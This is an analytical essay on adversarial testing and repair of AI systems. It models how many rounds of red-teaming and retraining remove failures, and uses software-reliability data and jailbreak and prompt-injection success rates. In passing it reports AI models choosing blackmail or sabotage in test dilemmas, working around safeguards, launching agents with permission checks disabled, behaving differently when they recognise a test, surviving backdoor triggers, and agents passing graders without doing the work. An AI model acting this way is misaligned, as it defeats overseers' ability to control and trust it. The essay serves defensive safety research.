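Redwood's doubling is the cleaner measurement because people attacked the original and retrained classifiers during the same period. The Go attackers had different starting points and budgets, so their results do not give a comparable figure for the whole process. They do show that the amount of training an attack needs can vary widely for the same repaired program. The second separate attacker needed 211 GPU-days of additional training to win 91% of games at 512 visits, but it made almost no progress at 4,096 visits.

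The failures in the two projects may also have had different causes. Some of the injury classifier's errors probably came from a poor understanding of the stories, and a larger model could make fewer such errors without any adversarial training. KataGo already played far better than people, and further training on its usual self-play games did not remove the cyclic weakness. The Go results are therefore stronger evidence that a system can perform well on average and still have failures that are easy to exploit.

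Neither project shows whether retraining on attacks makes a system more reliable in ordinary use. Redwood's test on ordinary stories had too few failures to tell, and Tseng and colleagues measured general playing strength, not how often cyclic positions cause losses in games between ordinary opponents. The Go project also provides little evidence of how well people would find new weaknesses by themselves, since Pelrine copied strategies that programs had discovered.

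Both projects stopped searching before they ran out of failures to find. Redwood's contractors were still finding failures when the experiment ended, and Tseng and colleagues stopped after nine rounds because they had used up their computing budget. They think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still protect a Go program completely, and suggest developing faster ways to find varied attacks. Nine rounds were too few to show how large that collection would have to be.

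## How many repairs would cover every failure

Tseng and colleagues could not tell how many attacks a Go program would have to train on before no attack worked. Majumdar and Chavan use a mathematical model to answer a simpler version of this question. In their model, the answer depends on how often testers reach the remaining failures, how much each repair covers, and whether repairs last.

### A fixed number of failures

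Suppose that an AI model starts with $N$ failures and that three assumptions hold in every round:

- **Discovery:** whatever has happened so far, testers have at least a chance $e$ of finding each remaining failure.
- **Repair:** developers repair every failure that testers find before the next round starts.
- **Retention:** retraining never makes the model fail on an input that it already handled correctly.

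The probability that any failure remains after $t$ rounds is then at most

$$N(1-e)^t.$$

The proof starts with a single failure. It survives each round with probability at most $1-e$ and can't return after a repair, so it is still there after $t$ rounds with probability at most $(1-e)^t$. The probability that at least one of the $N$ failures remains can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most $N(1-e)^t$. The rounds don't have to be independent. Testers can change tactics as they learn, as long as every remaining failure keeps its minimum chance of discovery.

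For example, if a model has 1,000 failures and testers have a 10% chance of finding each one per round, the same formula gives an average of at most 122 failures remaining after 20 rounds and about 5 after 50. After 110 rounds, the chance that any failure remains is below 1%. None of the experiments with human attackers described earlier ran for more than 20 rounds.

A thousand times as many failures would add only 66 rounds if $e$ stayed the same, but $e$ is limited by the number of failures. If testers can report at most $k$ failures per round, their chances of finding the individual failures add up to at most $k$, so $e$ can't start above $k/N$. For a language model, $N$ may be enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are $10^{5000}$ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. If even a tiny share of them are failures, testers have no realistic chance of finding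 each one, so repairs have to cover far more than the inputs that people find.

### Inputs that keep growing

The set of possible inputs can also grow. A chatbot that accepts longer conversations or gains a new tool can fail in ways that were impossible before. Majumdar and Chavan let this growth continue forever, with a finite number of inputs possible at any given time. If each failure has some fixed chance of discovery from the moment it becomes possible, developers will eventually repair every one, though there may never be a time when all the failures possible at that point have been repaired.

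Suppose that the failures are $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and so on without end, and that developers repair one per round, in order. They will repair the millionth failure in round one million, but infinitely many others will remain after that round. For every failure there is a round by which it has gone, but there is no round by which every failure has gone. With a finite number of failures, developers could simply wait for the last repair. Here there is no last repair. (If the length of inputs stays below a fixed limit, the number of failures is finite, and developers do finish.)

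The model can still become much more reliable for ordinary users. Suppose users meet $x_1$ once in 2,000 uses, $x_2$ once in 4,000, and each later failure half as often as the one before. The failure rate in use then starts at one in 1,000 and halves with every round. After ten rounds, it is about one in a million, although infinitely many failures remain. More generally, under these assumptions the average failure rate in use, $p(V_t)$, approaches zero as long as the mix of ordinary inputs stays the same. However, an attacker who can search for long enough will always have another failure to find, and ordinary users may start having the longer conversations and using the new tools in which the newest failures occur.

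New failures can also hide progress from testers. If every round adds 50 new failures and testers have a 10% chance of finding each remaining failure, the number remaining settles at around 500. Testers then report about 50 failures per round indefinitely, even though each failure lasts only ten rounds on average and the total would grow by 50 every round without repairs.

The chance of finding a particular failure can even shrink over time, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. If the chance is $1/(t+1)$ in round $t$, the failure survives $n$ rounds with probability

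$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{n+1},$$

which approaches zero. If the chance is $1/(t+1)^2$ instead, the failure has a 50% chance of surviving forever. The general condition is that the chances, added up over all rounds, must grow without limit. Testers who lose interest in one kind of attack too quickly may therefore never finish repairing it, even if they never abandon it completely.

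### Fixed guardrails and updated ones

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that for any fixed set of guardrails (the rules and filters that keep an AI system within a policy), some attack will get past them. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

The proof uses a checker that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. For each forbidden prompt, there is a statement that every program able to print it is more than $n$ bits long. This statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. A program can search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one of these statements, then print the prompt. The program's length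 grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so for large $n$ it is shorter than $n$ bits. But then it has printed a prompt that, according to the accepted statement, no program that short can print. So for large $n$ the checker can never accept any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

The claim that some attack always gets through rests more on Vassilev's informal argument that language offers unlimited ways to disguise a request than on the proof. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of a program, not about whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it, and a filter that refused everything would stop every attack. The proof also takes its prompts from the set that the policy already blocks.

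*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that, for certain kinds of dangerous behavior, no algorithm can check the programs an AI agent tries to run and block every dangerous one while allowing every safe one. A finite blacklist can't even block all the dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many. But a guardrail can also be a general rule, and one rule can block infinitely many inputs.

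In reply to Vassilev, Majumdar and Chavan point out that even if every fixed defense misses some attack, the missed attack can change when developers update the defense. In the example with one repair per round, every version of the model has failures, but no failure lasts forever. Majumdar and Chavan add that if the set of attacks is finite, updates eventually cover each one, and earlier protection lasts, then some version must cover them all.

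Vassilev also recommends updates, and notes that a new policy may stop an attack that worked against an old one. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced the published version of the proof in June 2026 as support for continuous monitoring and updating. The agency advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

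### Repairs that cover whole families

So far, each repair has fixed only the input that testers found. Developers usually hope that a repair will also fix similar inputs, so they want a large repair region.

Majumdar and Chavan compare the two cases with what mathematicians call the coupon collector's problem. Suppose that there are $N$ failures and that each attempt lands on one of them at random, including those that developers have already repaired. When $k$ failures remain, an attempt finds one of them with probability $k/N$, so the next discovery takes $N/k$ attempts on average. Adding up these waits gives the average number of attempts needed to repair everything:

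$$\frac{N}{N}+\frac{N}{N-1}+\cdots+\frac{N}{1}=N H_N,\qquad H_N=1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1N.$$

If the failures instead form $m$ families of equal size and one repair clears a whole family, the same reasoning gives $mH_m$. The table shows the results for 10,000 failures.

| Failures cleared per repair | Number of families | Average attempts to clear everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | about 97,900 |
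| 10 | 1,000 | about 7,490 |
| 100 | 100 | about 519 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 29 |

After 519 attempts, a developer whose repairs each fixed one input would have repaired only about 506 of the 10,000 failures. The breadth of a repair therefore matters more than the number of attacks collected. Even if attackers never found a failure that developers had already repaired, repairing all 10,000 would take 10,000 attempts if each repair fixed one failure and 100 if each fixed a family of 100.

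Most of the attempts are spent finding the last few failures. With single repairs, the first 5,000 failures take about 6,900 attempts, and the last 100 take about 51,900. These figures assume that every failure is equally easy to find, and unequal chances would make the search longer.

Narrow repairs increase the number of attempts needed more than unreliable ones do. If a repair clears its family of failures only half the time and otherwise changes nothing, the average for 100 families doubles from about 520 attempts to about 1,040. If each repair always works but clears only ten failures instead of 100, the average rises more than fourteenfold from the same 520.

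### How far real repairs reach

Real failures don't divide neatly into families, and failures that a person would group together may not form a single repair region for a training method. Nearly all the successful attacks on Go programs used the same idea, but each repair covered only some versions of it, so $m$ in the model was much larger than people would have guessed.

Retraining on a reported failure can easily be too narrow. *Patcher* (2026) discusses models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training that makes a model drop its safeguards. Fine-tuning such a model on one reported case typically overfits to that case, so the trigger may still work in other contexts. Canesse and colleagues warn that a repair may block the exact prompts used to test it but fail on close variants, so their tests included paraphrases, translations, and changes of punctuation or spelling.

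*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports more encouraging results. The researchers took one successful example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model write about 1,000 similar ones per strategy, and trained a filter on them. New attacks using the same strategies then succeeded 99.6% less often on average, and attacks using modified versions succeeded 93.6% less often. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. One example of a strategy was therefore enough to block most attacks that used it. The filter was separate from the chatbot, so the results don't show that retraining the chatbot itself would work as well.

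The content of the training examples can matter more than their number or their similarity to the failure. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes chose to blackmail someone or sabotage research to achieve a goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix this. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in these tests after different kinds of training.

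| Additional training | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good behavior in very similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that discussed ethics and values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this improved data | about 1% |

Training on 3 million tokens of examples in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas matched the best result, which had taken about 85 million tokens. The model trained on this advice also did better on a separate, broader audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, rarely resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from the test.

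Small-scale experiments in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also found that training on the reason for a behavior generalizes better than training on examples alone. But both projects used model-written data, and neither tested whether explanations would broaden repairs of failures that human attackers find.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

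Each way in which the assumptions can fail leads to a different kind of failure migration.

| What goes wrong | What people see next | Where the failures came from |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can't reach some failures | A new group of attackers or a different search finds many failures | They existed before the repair |
| A repair covers only part of a family | A slightly changed version of an old attack works | They existed before the repair |
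| Retraining undoes an earlier repair | An old attack works again | Developers had repaired them, but they returned |
| Retraining breaks something that worked | The model fails on inputs that it used to handle correctly | Retraining created them |
| The system accepts new kinds of input | Attacks work through a new tool or in longer conversations | The new inputs made them possible |

The assumption about discovery is the easiest to break without noticing. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that combined topics, invented identities, goals and tactics from fixed lists. It found a weakness on 63.5% of attempts before the repair and 4.3% after one round, and many of the remaining failures were more ambiguous cases. But the attacker wrote only single text messages, so it could not find failures that require a conversation or an image. For those failures $e$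 is zero, and more rounds with the same attacker would never find them.

A search can also stop covering failures that it could reach. Tava's attackers became less varied as they learned what worked, which probably reduced their chances of finding other failures. Liang and colleagues limited this problem by capping how often their attacker could choose any one item from its lists. Combining several discovery methods also helps, as long as, for each failure, developers keep using at least one method that can find it. User reports can fill some gaps, but they come after the failure has happened, and the model's guarantee of eventual repair doesn't prevent that first harm.

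The repair assumption is hard to check when a model's answers vary. If an attack works 10% of the time, it will fail a single retest 90% of the time even if the developers haven't repaired anything. They would need 29 retests to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) separately tested whether a repair worked, how broadly it applied and what side effects it had, using a small network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method that calculates a small change to one layer and guarantees that the network gives the required answers.

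| Result | Fine-tuning | Guaranteed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the sampled inputs used for repair (3 before) | 181 | 0 |
| Related errors fixed, out of 5,466 not used for repair | 5,250 | 5,176 |
| Correct answers that became wrong, out of 5,466 | 650 | 0 |

Fine-tuning generalized well to related errors but violated the other two assumptions, because it made the network worse on the inputs it was supposed to repair and created hundreds of new failures elsewhere. The guaranteed method covered every point on ten two-dimensional slices of the input space, so a finite number of repairs can sometimes cover infinitely many failures. But chatbot developers have no comparable guarantee. This network had only 13,350 parameters, and the method still could not handle its full five-dimensional input space.

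A small loss of retention is enough to prevent complete coverage. Suppose that testers find 10% of the remaining failures in each round, but retraining undoes 1% of earlier repairs. The share of the original failures that remain settles where repairs and losses balance:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.10+0.01}\approx 9\%.$$

About 91 of the 1,000 original failures would remain at any one time, however long the process continued. Language models sometimes lose the effects of earlier safety training, but Dinan and colleagues' classifiers mostly kept their improvements when the researchers retained the old data.

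Under the retention assumption, an update neither undoes earlier repairs nor causes new failures on attacks that the model already resisted. But Majumdar and Chavan's basic model doesn't count refusals of harmless requests as failures, so a chatbot that refused everything would have complete coverage after one round. Majumdar and Chavan therefore suggest testing every update against two growing lists, one of attacks that the system must block and one of harmless inputs that it must allow. Passing guarantees correct behavior only on the listed cases, and developers would need a separate argument to extend the guarantee to a whole family.

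## Why rare failures outlast many rounds of repair

Real failures differ enormously in how easy they are to find, although the previous section mostly treated them as equally easy. These differences alone can make the discovery rate drop quickly and then hardly change, even if every repair works.

Suppose that an attempt lands on failure $i$ with probability $q_i$, and that developers repair each failure as soon as someone finds it. (A "failure" here can be a whole family of inputs, as long as one repair removes the family.) Failure $i$ survives $n$ attempts with probability $(1-q_i)^n$, and the next attempt then has a chance $q_i$ of finding it. Adding up all the failures gives the expected discovery rate after $n$ attempts:

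$$r(n)=\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^n.$$

In this invented example, a model fails on 30% of attempts. Ten common kinds of failure account for a third of those failed attempts, 1,000 uncommon kinds for another third, and 100,000 rare kinds for the rest. The table shows how much each group still contributes to the failure rate as the search continues.

| Attempts so far | 10 failures, each hit once in 100 attempts | 1,000 failures, each hit once in 10,000 | 100,000 failures, each hit once in a million | Discovery rate |
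|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 23.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 19.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

The common failures disappear within the first 1,000 attempts. By then developers have made about 200 repairs, and the failure rate has fallen by 11 percentage points. The next 9,000 attempts lead to about 1,400 more repairs, but these lower the rate by only 5.5 points.

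In most of the studies described earlier, developers repaired failures between rounds. If repairs in this example were also made between rounds, with 1,000 attempts per round, the fooling rate in the first four rounds would be 30%, 19.0%, 18.2% and 17.4%. The human results from 2019 and 2020 followed roughly the same pattern, although in this example every repair works and the attackers never improve. A plateau after the first retraining is therefore not good evidence that retraining has stopped working.

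### A ceiling on the discovery rate

Software engineers have studied the same problem for decades. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) showed that if a program starts with $N$ faults and every repair works, its average failure rate after time $t$ is at most $N/(et)$, where $e\approx2.718$. This bound holds no matter how the failure rates differ between faults.

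Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, derived the version for separate attempts. A single failure contributes $q(1-q)^n$ to the discovery rate. This is small if $q$ is tiny, because attempts seldom land on the failure, and also if $q$ is large, because someone has probably found it already. The worst case lies in between, where the derivative is zero:

$$(1-q)^n-nq(1-q)^{n-1}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

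With this value of $q$, the contribution is

$$\frac1n\left(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\right)^{n+1}<\frac{1}{en},$$

because $(1-1/m)^m$ is always less than $1/e$. No failure can contribute more than this, so $N$ failures together give

$$r(n)<\frac{N}{en}.$$

For 1,000 failures and 10,000 attempts, the ceiling is $1{,}000/(2.718\times10{,}000)$, or about 3.7%. The 1,000 uncommon failures in the table reach almost exactly this figure after 10,000 attempts, because their probability is close to the worst possible for a search of that length.

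The ceiling falls slowly, because halving it always requires doubling the total number of attempts. Getting it below 0.1% in this example would take about 368,000 attempts. The ceiling is also not useful early on, since it stays above 100% until the number of attempts exceeds about 37% of the number of failures.

The result assumes that developers repair faults immediately, that a repair affects nothing else, and that the mix of inputs stays the same. Bishop notes that faulty repairs and changes in use can produce a saw-tooth pattern, in which the failure rate jumps and then falls again. In one of Bishop's examples, a program has two branches of equal length, and testers send 99% of their tests down one. If users later use both branches equally, the average ceiling for the program rises 17-fold, because the tests had barely touched the other branch. This resembles the rebounds described earlier,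 when attackers of hate-speech and offensive-language classifiers began to use emoji or conversation.

### What a flat rate would mean

The formulas can also be used in reverse, to calculate the minimum number of failures a model began with from its discovery rate. If attackers make 1,000 attempts in each of 20 rounds and the discovery rate falls only from 10% to 9%, the ceiling implies that the model began with at least $e\times20{,}000\times0.09$, or about 4,900, failures.

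A rate that has hardly fallen implies even more than that. Spreading the initial 10% evenly over $N$ failures makes the rate fall as slowly as possible for that $N$, and it is then about

$$10\%\times e^{-0.1n/N}$$

after $n$ attempts. For this to be 9% after 20,000 attempts, $N$ must be about 19,000. Developers would have repaired only about 1,900 of these failures, and if some were easier to find than others, the total would have to be larger still.

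If a supply that large seems implausible, one of the assumptions must be wrong. The repairs may not work, retraining may create failures about as fast as it removes them, or the attackers may be improving. Developers can check for these by replaying old attacks and close variants, running new failures on the previous model, and using a frozen-model control, as described earlier. A very large supply is the best remaining explanation only if none of these tests finds another cause.

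### Estimating what a search has missed

Developers can also estimate the remaining supply from the failures that people find, using a method named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose that people make $n$ attempts on a model that nobody repairs in the meantime, and that someone sorts the successful ones into kinds. The probability that failure $i$ turns up exactly once is $nq_i(1-q_i)^{n-1}$. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that turn up exactly once, its expected value divided by $n$ is therefore

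$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n}=\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{n-1}=r(n-1).$$

This is the discovery rate described earlier, but after one fewer attempt, so $f_1/n$ estimates the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind of failure. Dividing $f_1$ by the number of successful attempts instead estimates the chance that the next successful attempt will reveal a new kind.

For example, suppose that 50 out of 500 attempts succeed, and that the successes fall into 16 kinds:

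| Times each kind appeared | Number of kinds | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 15 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

Ten of the 16 kinds of failure appeared only once among the 50 successes, so the chance that the next success is of a new kind is about 10/50, or 20%. Across all 500 attempts, the rate of new kinds is about 10/500, or 2%. If developers repair all 16 kinds and the attackers search as before, the fooling rate should fall from 10% to about 2%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only ten kinds, and the true chance that the next success is of a new kind could easily be 10% or 35%.

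Developers can compare the forecast with the results of the next round. If attackers succeed on 8% of attempts instead of the predicted 2%, either the repairs were incomplete, retraining created new failures, or the attackers changed how they search.

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next attempts come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so its forecast will be too low if attackers move towards failures that nobody has found.

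Repetition also distorts the estimate. If one person in the example had used the most common trick another 150 times, the estimated chance of finding a new kind of failure would be 10/200, or 5%, although the model would have just as many undiscovered failures. Automated attackers whose attacks become less varied, as Tava's did, could make a model look nearly free of undiscovered failures in the same way.

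The estimate also depends on how the judge sorts failures into kinds. If the judge treats every new wording as a new kind, almost every kind appears only once and the estimate approaches 100%. A forecast of the effect of repair should count failures that disappear together as one kind, but developers of language models can't know which failures those are until they have retrained the model.

### Old faults in IBM software and OpenBSD

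To measure how rare a fault is, researchers need to know how much people used the program. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, points out that most data on software faults lack this information. One exception is Adams's (1984) study of IBM software, which had usage data because IBM charged customers by machine use.

About a third of the faults in these large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite this as evidence that faults differ greatly in how often they cause errors. A single customer would almost certainly never encounter a given one of these faults, but it would cause an error about once a year across 5,000 machines running continuously.

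Adams found that most of the benefit of fixing faults before they cause trouble came from a small number of frequent ones, which people found early. Fixes could also introduce new errors. Adams therefore thought that, for most faults found after a program had seen hundreds of months of use, a typical customer would do better to wait for a problem than to install every fix in advance. The same reasoning applies to retraining, where a repair for a very rare failure can easily do more harm than good if it has even small side effects on common inputs.

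Returns diminished quickly in Littlewood and Strigini's example. While testers of a military-style command and control system went from the 40th failure to the 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Working backward from these figures with the $N/(et)$ ceiling suggests that the program began with at least 190 faults, so about 60 or more would have remained after 130 successful repairs.

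Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, explain why failure rates might vary so much. A fault deep inside a program causes an error only if the program makes a series of decisions that lead to it, so its failure rate is roughly a product of many probabilities. Products of many varying factors tend towards a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve.

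For seven versions of IBM and Stratus software, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the natural logarithms was between about 2.6 and 3.5. With a value of 3, the middle two thirds of the faults differ in frequency by a factor of up to about 400. If the rates do follow this distribution, Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling becomes

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma t}.$$

For 1,000 faults, $t=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=3$, the ceiling is about 1.3% instead of 3.7%. A wider spread lowers it because fewer faults have rates close to the worst possible value.

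Researchers have argued about whether repairing security flaws leaves fewer to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla found that the data could not rule out that flaws are discovered at a constant rate over long periods. If the rate were constant, finding and repairing flaws would do little to make a program safer.

Ozment and Schechter (2006) answered in *Milk or Wine* with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay special attention to security. They traced each of 140 vulnerabilities reported between 1998 and 2005 to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop.

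The supply of flaws was shrinking slowly. Half of the original vulnerabilities that people reported went undiscovered for more than two and a half years. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only one fitted the data acceptably. It implied that people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities and that about 40 remained. Exponential models, which assume that all flaws are equally easy to find, did not fit.

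This is good evidence that reports declined, but weaker evidence that the flaws became harder to find, because nobody recorded how many people were looking or how hard they tried. Interest in old code may have faded. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found that factors outside a program affect the rate of discovery much more than the program's quality does. The decline may also have been slower than it would be for a typical program, because OpenBSD's developers had audited the code extensively before the study began and had probably removed many of the easiest flaws.

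In a later study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD until 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities and found that the number per line of code fell in every release except one, which had nine vulnerabilities in its new code and six newly discovered ones in older code. New code did not become reliably safer over the years, so developers kept adding vulnerabilities while they repaired old ones. Half of the vulnerabilities went unrepaired for more than 477 days, and a tenth for more than seven years.

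### Programs attacked again after a repair

Researchers can now use AI attackers to find what a repair has missed, instead of waiting years. In *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent attacked programs with 101 known vulnerabilities and another repaired them. In 41% of runs, the attacker found a different way to exploit the same vulnerability after a repair had blocked the original attack.

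Iranmanesh and colleagues then had the second agent repair these new failures too, and tested the final programs on attacks that neither agent had seen. They compared the results with those of an AI system that repaired each program once.

| Attacks not used during repair | Blocked after a single repair | Blocked after repeated attack and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the official fix stops | 78.1% | 84.7% |
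| Attacks that still work after the official fix | 42.1% | 62.5% |

Searching again helped, but more than a third of the attacks that had survived the official fixes still worked. The programs' developers later closed 14 of these gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, report a similar result for five programs whose flaws were not public, so the AI systems could not have learned about them from published reports. Another attack succeeded in 92 of the 524 tests (about 18%) in which the defender had stopped the original attack. Many of the tests came from the same sessions, and some examined unfinished repairs, so this figure isn't comparable with the 41% from the other study.

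*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on graders, the programs that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. An attack succeeded if an agent passed without doing the work. AI agents alternated between attacking and repairing the graders for up to ten rounds per task. The researchers then tested the repaired graders with a stronger AI attacker, both with and without descriptions of publicly known attacks.

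| Graders | Known attacks, before and after | Attacks without hints, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | 62% → 0% | 76% → 0% |
| Terminal Bench | 50% → 39% | 39% → 17% |

One likely reason for the difference is that all the KernelBench tasks use the same grader, so a repair made while working on one task could protect the rest. The Terminal Bench tasks have separate tests that share only some parts, so the same weakness may need many repairs. In terms of the earlier formulas, KernelBench has a much smaller $N$. The zeros show that repeated repair can remove every failure that a capable attacker can find, though KernelBench's grader may still have others.

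The project also shows that a failure that one attacker rarely finds can be much easier for another to find. Attackers who couldn't see the grader's code never found a particular weakness in 49 attempts on one KernelBench task, but attackers who could read the code found it twice. The probabilities $q_i$ therefore depend on how attackers search as well as on the program, and a better-informed search may find a failure that thousands of earlier attempts missed.

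### Where the comparison with neural networks holds

The formula for unequal failures also applies to neural networks, since it assumes only that failures have different probabilities and that repairs work. Bishop and Bloomfield's explanation for the spread may also apply, because many chatbot failures require a certain topic, wording and earlier conversation all at once, so their probabilities are also products of several factors. Whether the resulting distribution is close to log-normal is an open question.

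A model can answer the same input differently each time, which further widens the spread in how many attempts it takes to find different failures. If an input draws a harmful answer only once in 100 tries, attackers need about 100 times as many attempts to discover it as they would if it drew one every time.

The comparison is much weaker for repairs. A programmer usually changes a few lines and leaves the rest alone. After seven and a half years, 61% of OpenBSD's code was still the same as in the first version that Ozment and Schechter studied, so they could track the decline in the original flaws. Retraining can alter a network's behavior on any input, so none of its old failures is certain to stay the same.

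This can make retraining work better or worse than the formulas predict. Retraining may remove rare failures that nobody has found, as when Peng and colleagues' filter learned to block most attacks of a given style from one example. The discovery rate can then fall far below the ceiling of $N/(en)$. But retraining can also bring back old failures or create new ones, and then the ceiling no longer holds.

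Developers of neural networks also have no good way to estimate $N$. Software engineers can roughly estimate it from a program's length, because the number of faults grows roughly in proportion to length. No similar rule exists for the number of weights in a network or the size of its training data. In practice, developers can only use the ceiling in reverse, to work out how many failures a model must have had if the discovery rate is still high after a given number of attempts.

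Finally, a failure that is rare in ordinary use can be common under attack. Adams's 5,000-year faults did little harm because customers came across them only by accident. By contrast, the original program that attacked KataGo won most of its games by exploiting a single weakness. An attacker who knows how to cause a failure can repeat it deliberately or share the method with others.

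## From failures found in testing to failure probability in use

Developers who cannot repair every failure need to know how often users will encounter the ones that remain. The number of failures a red team finds doesn't measure this, because it grows with testing time and because testers look for inputs that ordinary users rarely write.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian research institute AI4I describes automated attacks on two Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests. It argues that with millions of interactions per day, the success rate it measured means a "steady, reproducible stream of harmful outputs". But that rate applies to attacks, and most interactions are not attacks. If a share $s$ of interactions are attacks, the overall failure rate is

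$$s\,q_t(V_t)+(1-s)\,p(V_t).$$

Suppose that a model has 10 million interactions a day, that one in 10,000 of them is an attack, and that 1% of attacks succeed. About ten attacks then succeed each day. Applying the 1% rate to every interaction would give 100,000.

In principle, developers could correct for the difference by weighting each failure by $p(x)/q_t(x)$, the probability that an ordinary user writes input $x$ divided by the probability that an attacker does. But nobody knows these probabilities for text that people write. The correction also misses failures on inputs that users might write but the attackers never would.

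### Three measures of reliability

The failure rate in use is an average over ordinary inputs. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring inside the company caught the model working around safeguards, or starting other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure includes only detected misbehavior, and customers may use the model differently.

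A developer may also want to know the chance of at least one failure among many uses, especially if a single failure could be catastrophic. This chance can be high even when the failure rate per use is tiny.

The third measure is the chance that a determined attacker succeeds within a set limit on attempts, hours or money. It can be close to 100% for a model that almost never fails in ordinary use. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt and 33.6% with ten.

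### What clean tests can rule out

Suppose that testers draw $n$ inputs at random from ordinary use and see no failures. If the failure rate is $r$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-r)^n$. Any rate for which this chance is below 5% is too high to be plausible, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is

$$r = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. Even that rate matters at the scale of popular chatbots. As Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, point out, ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a one-in-a-million behavior would occur about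 2,500 times a day.

The rule requires independent tests. If the 3,000 tests are 100 variants of each of 30 requests, and variants of the same request nearly always succeed or fail together, the developer learns little more than from 30 independent tests. The upper limit is then about 10%, not 0.1%.

The tests must also come from the kind of use the claim is about. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the model's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample from a larger set, attacks would succeed in at most about 2.3% of that set. The result doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary browsing, where most pages contain no attack, or an upper limit on the success rate of attackers who use other methods.

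A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published little about how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Drawing test inputs from real use makes them harder to recognize as tests.

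### Many uses and many attempts

If each use fails independently with probability $r$, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ uses is

$$1-(1-r)^k.$$

The table shows how this grows for a failure rate of one in a million.

| Uses | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |

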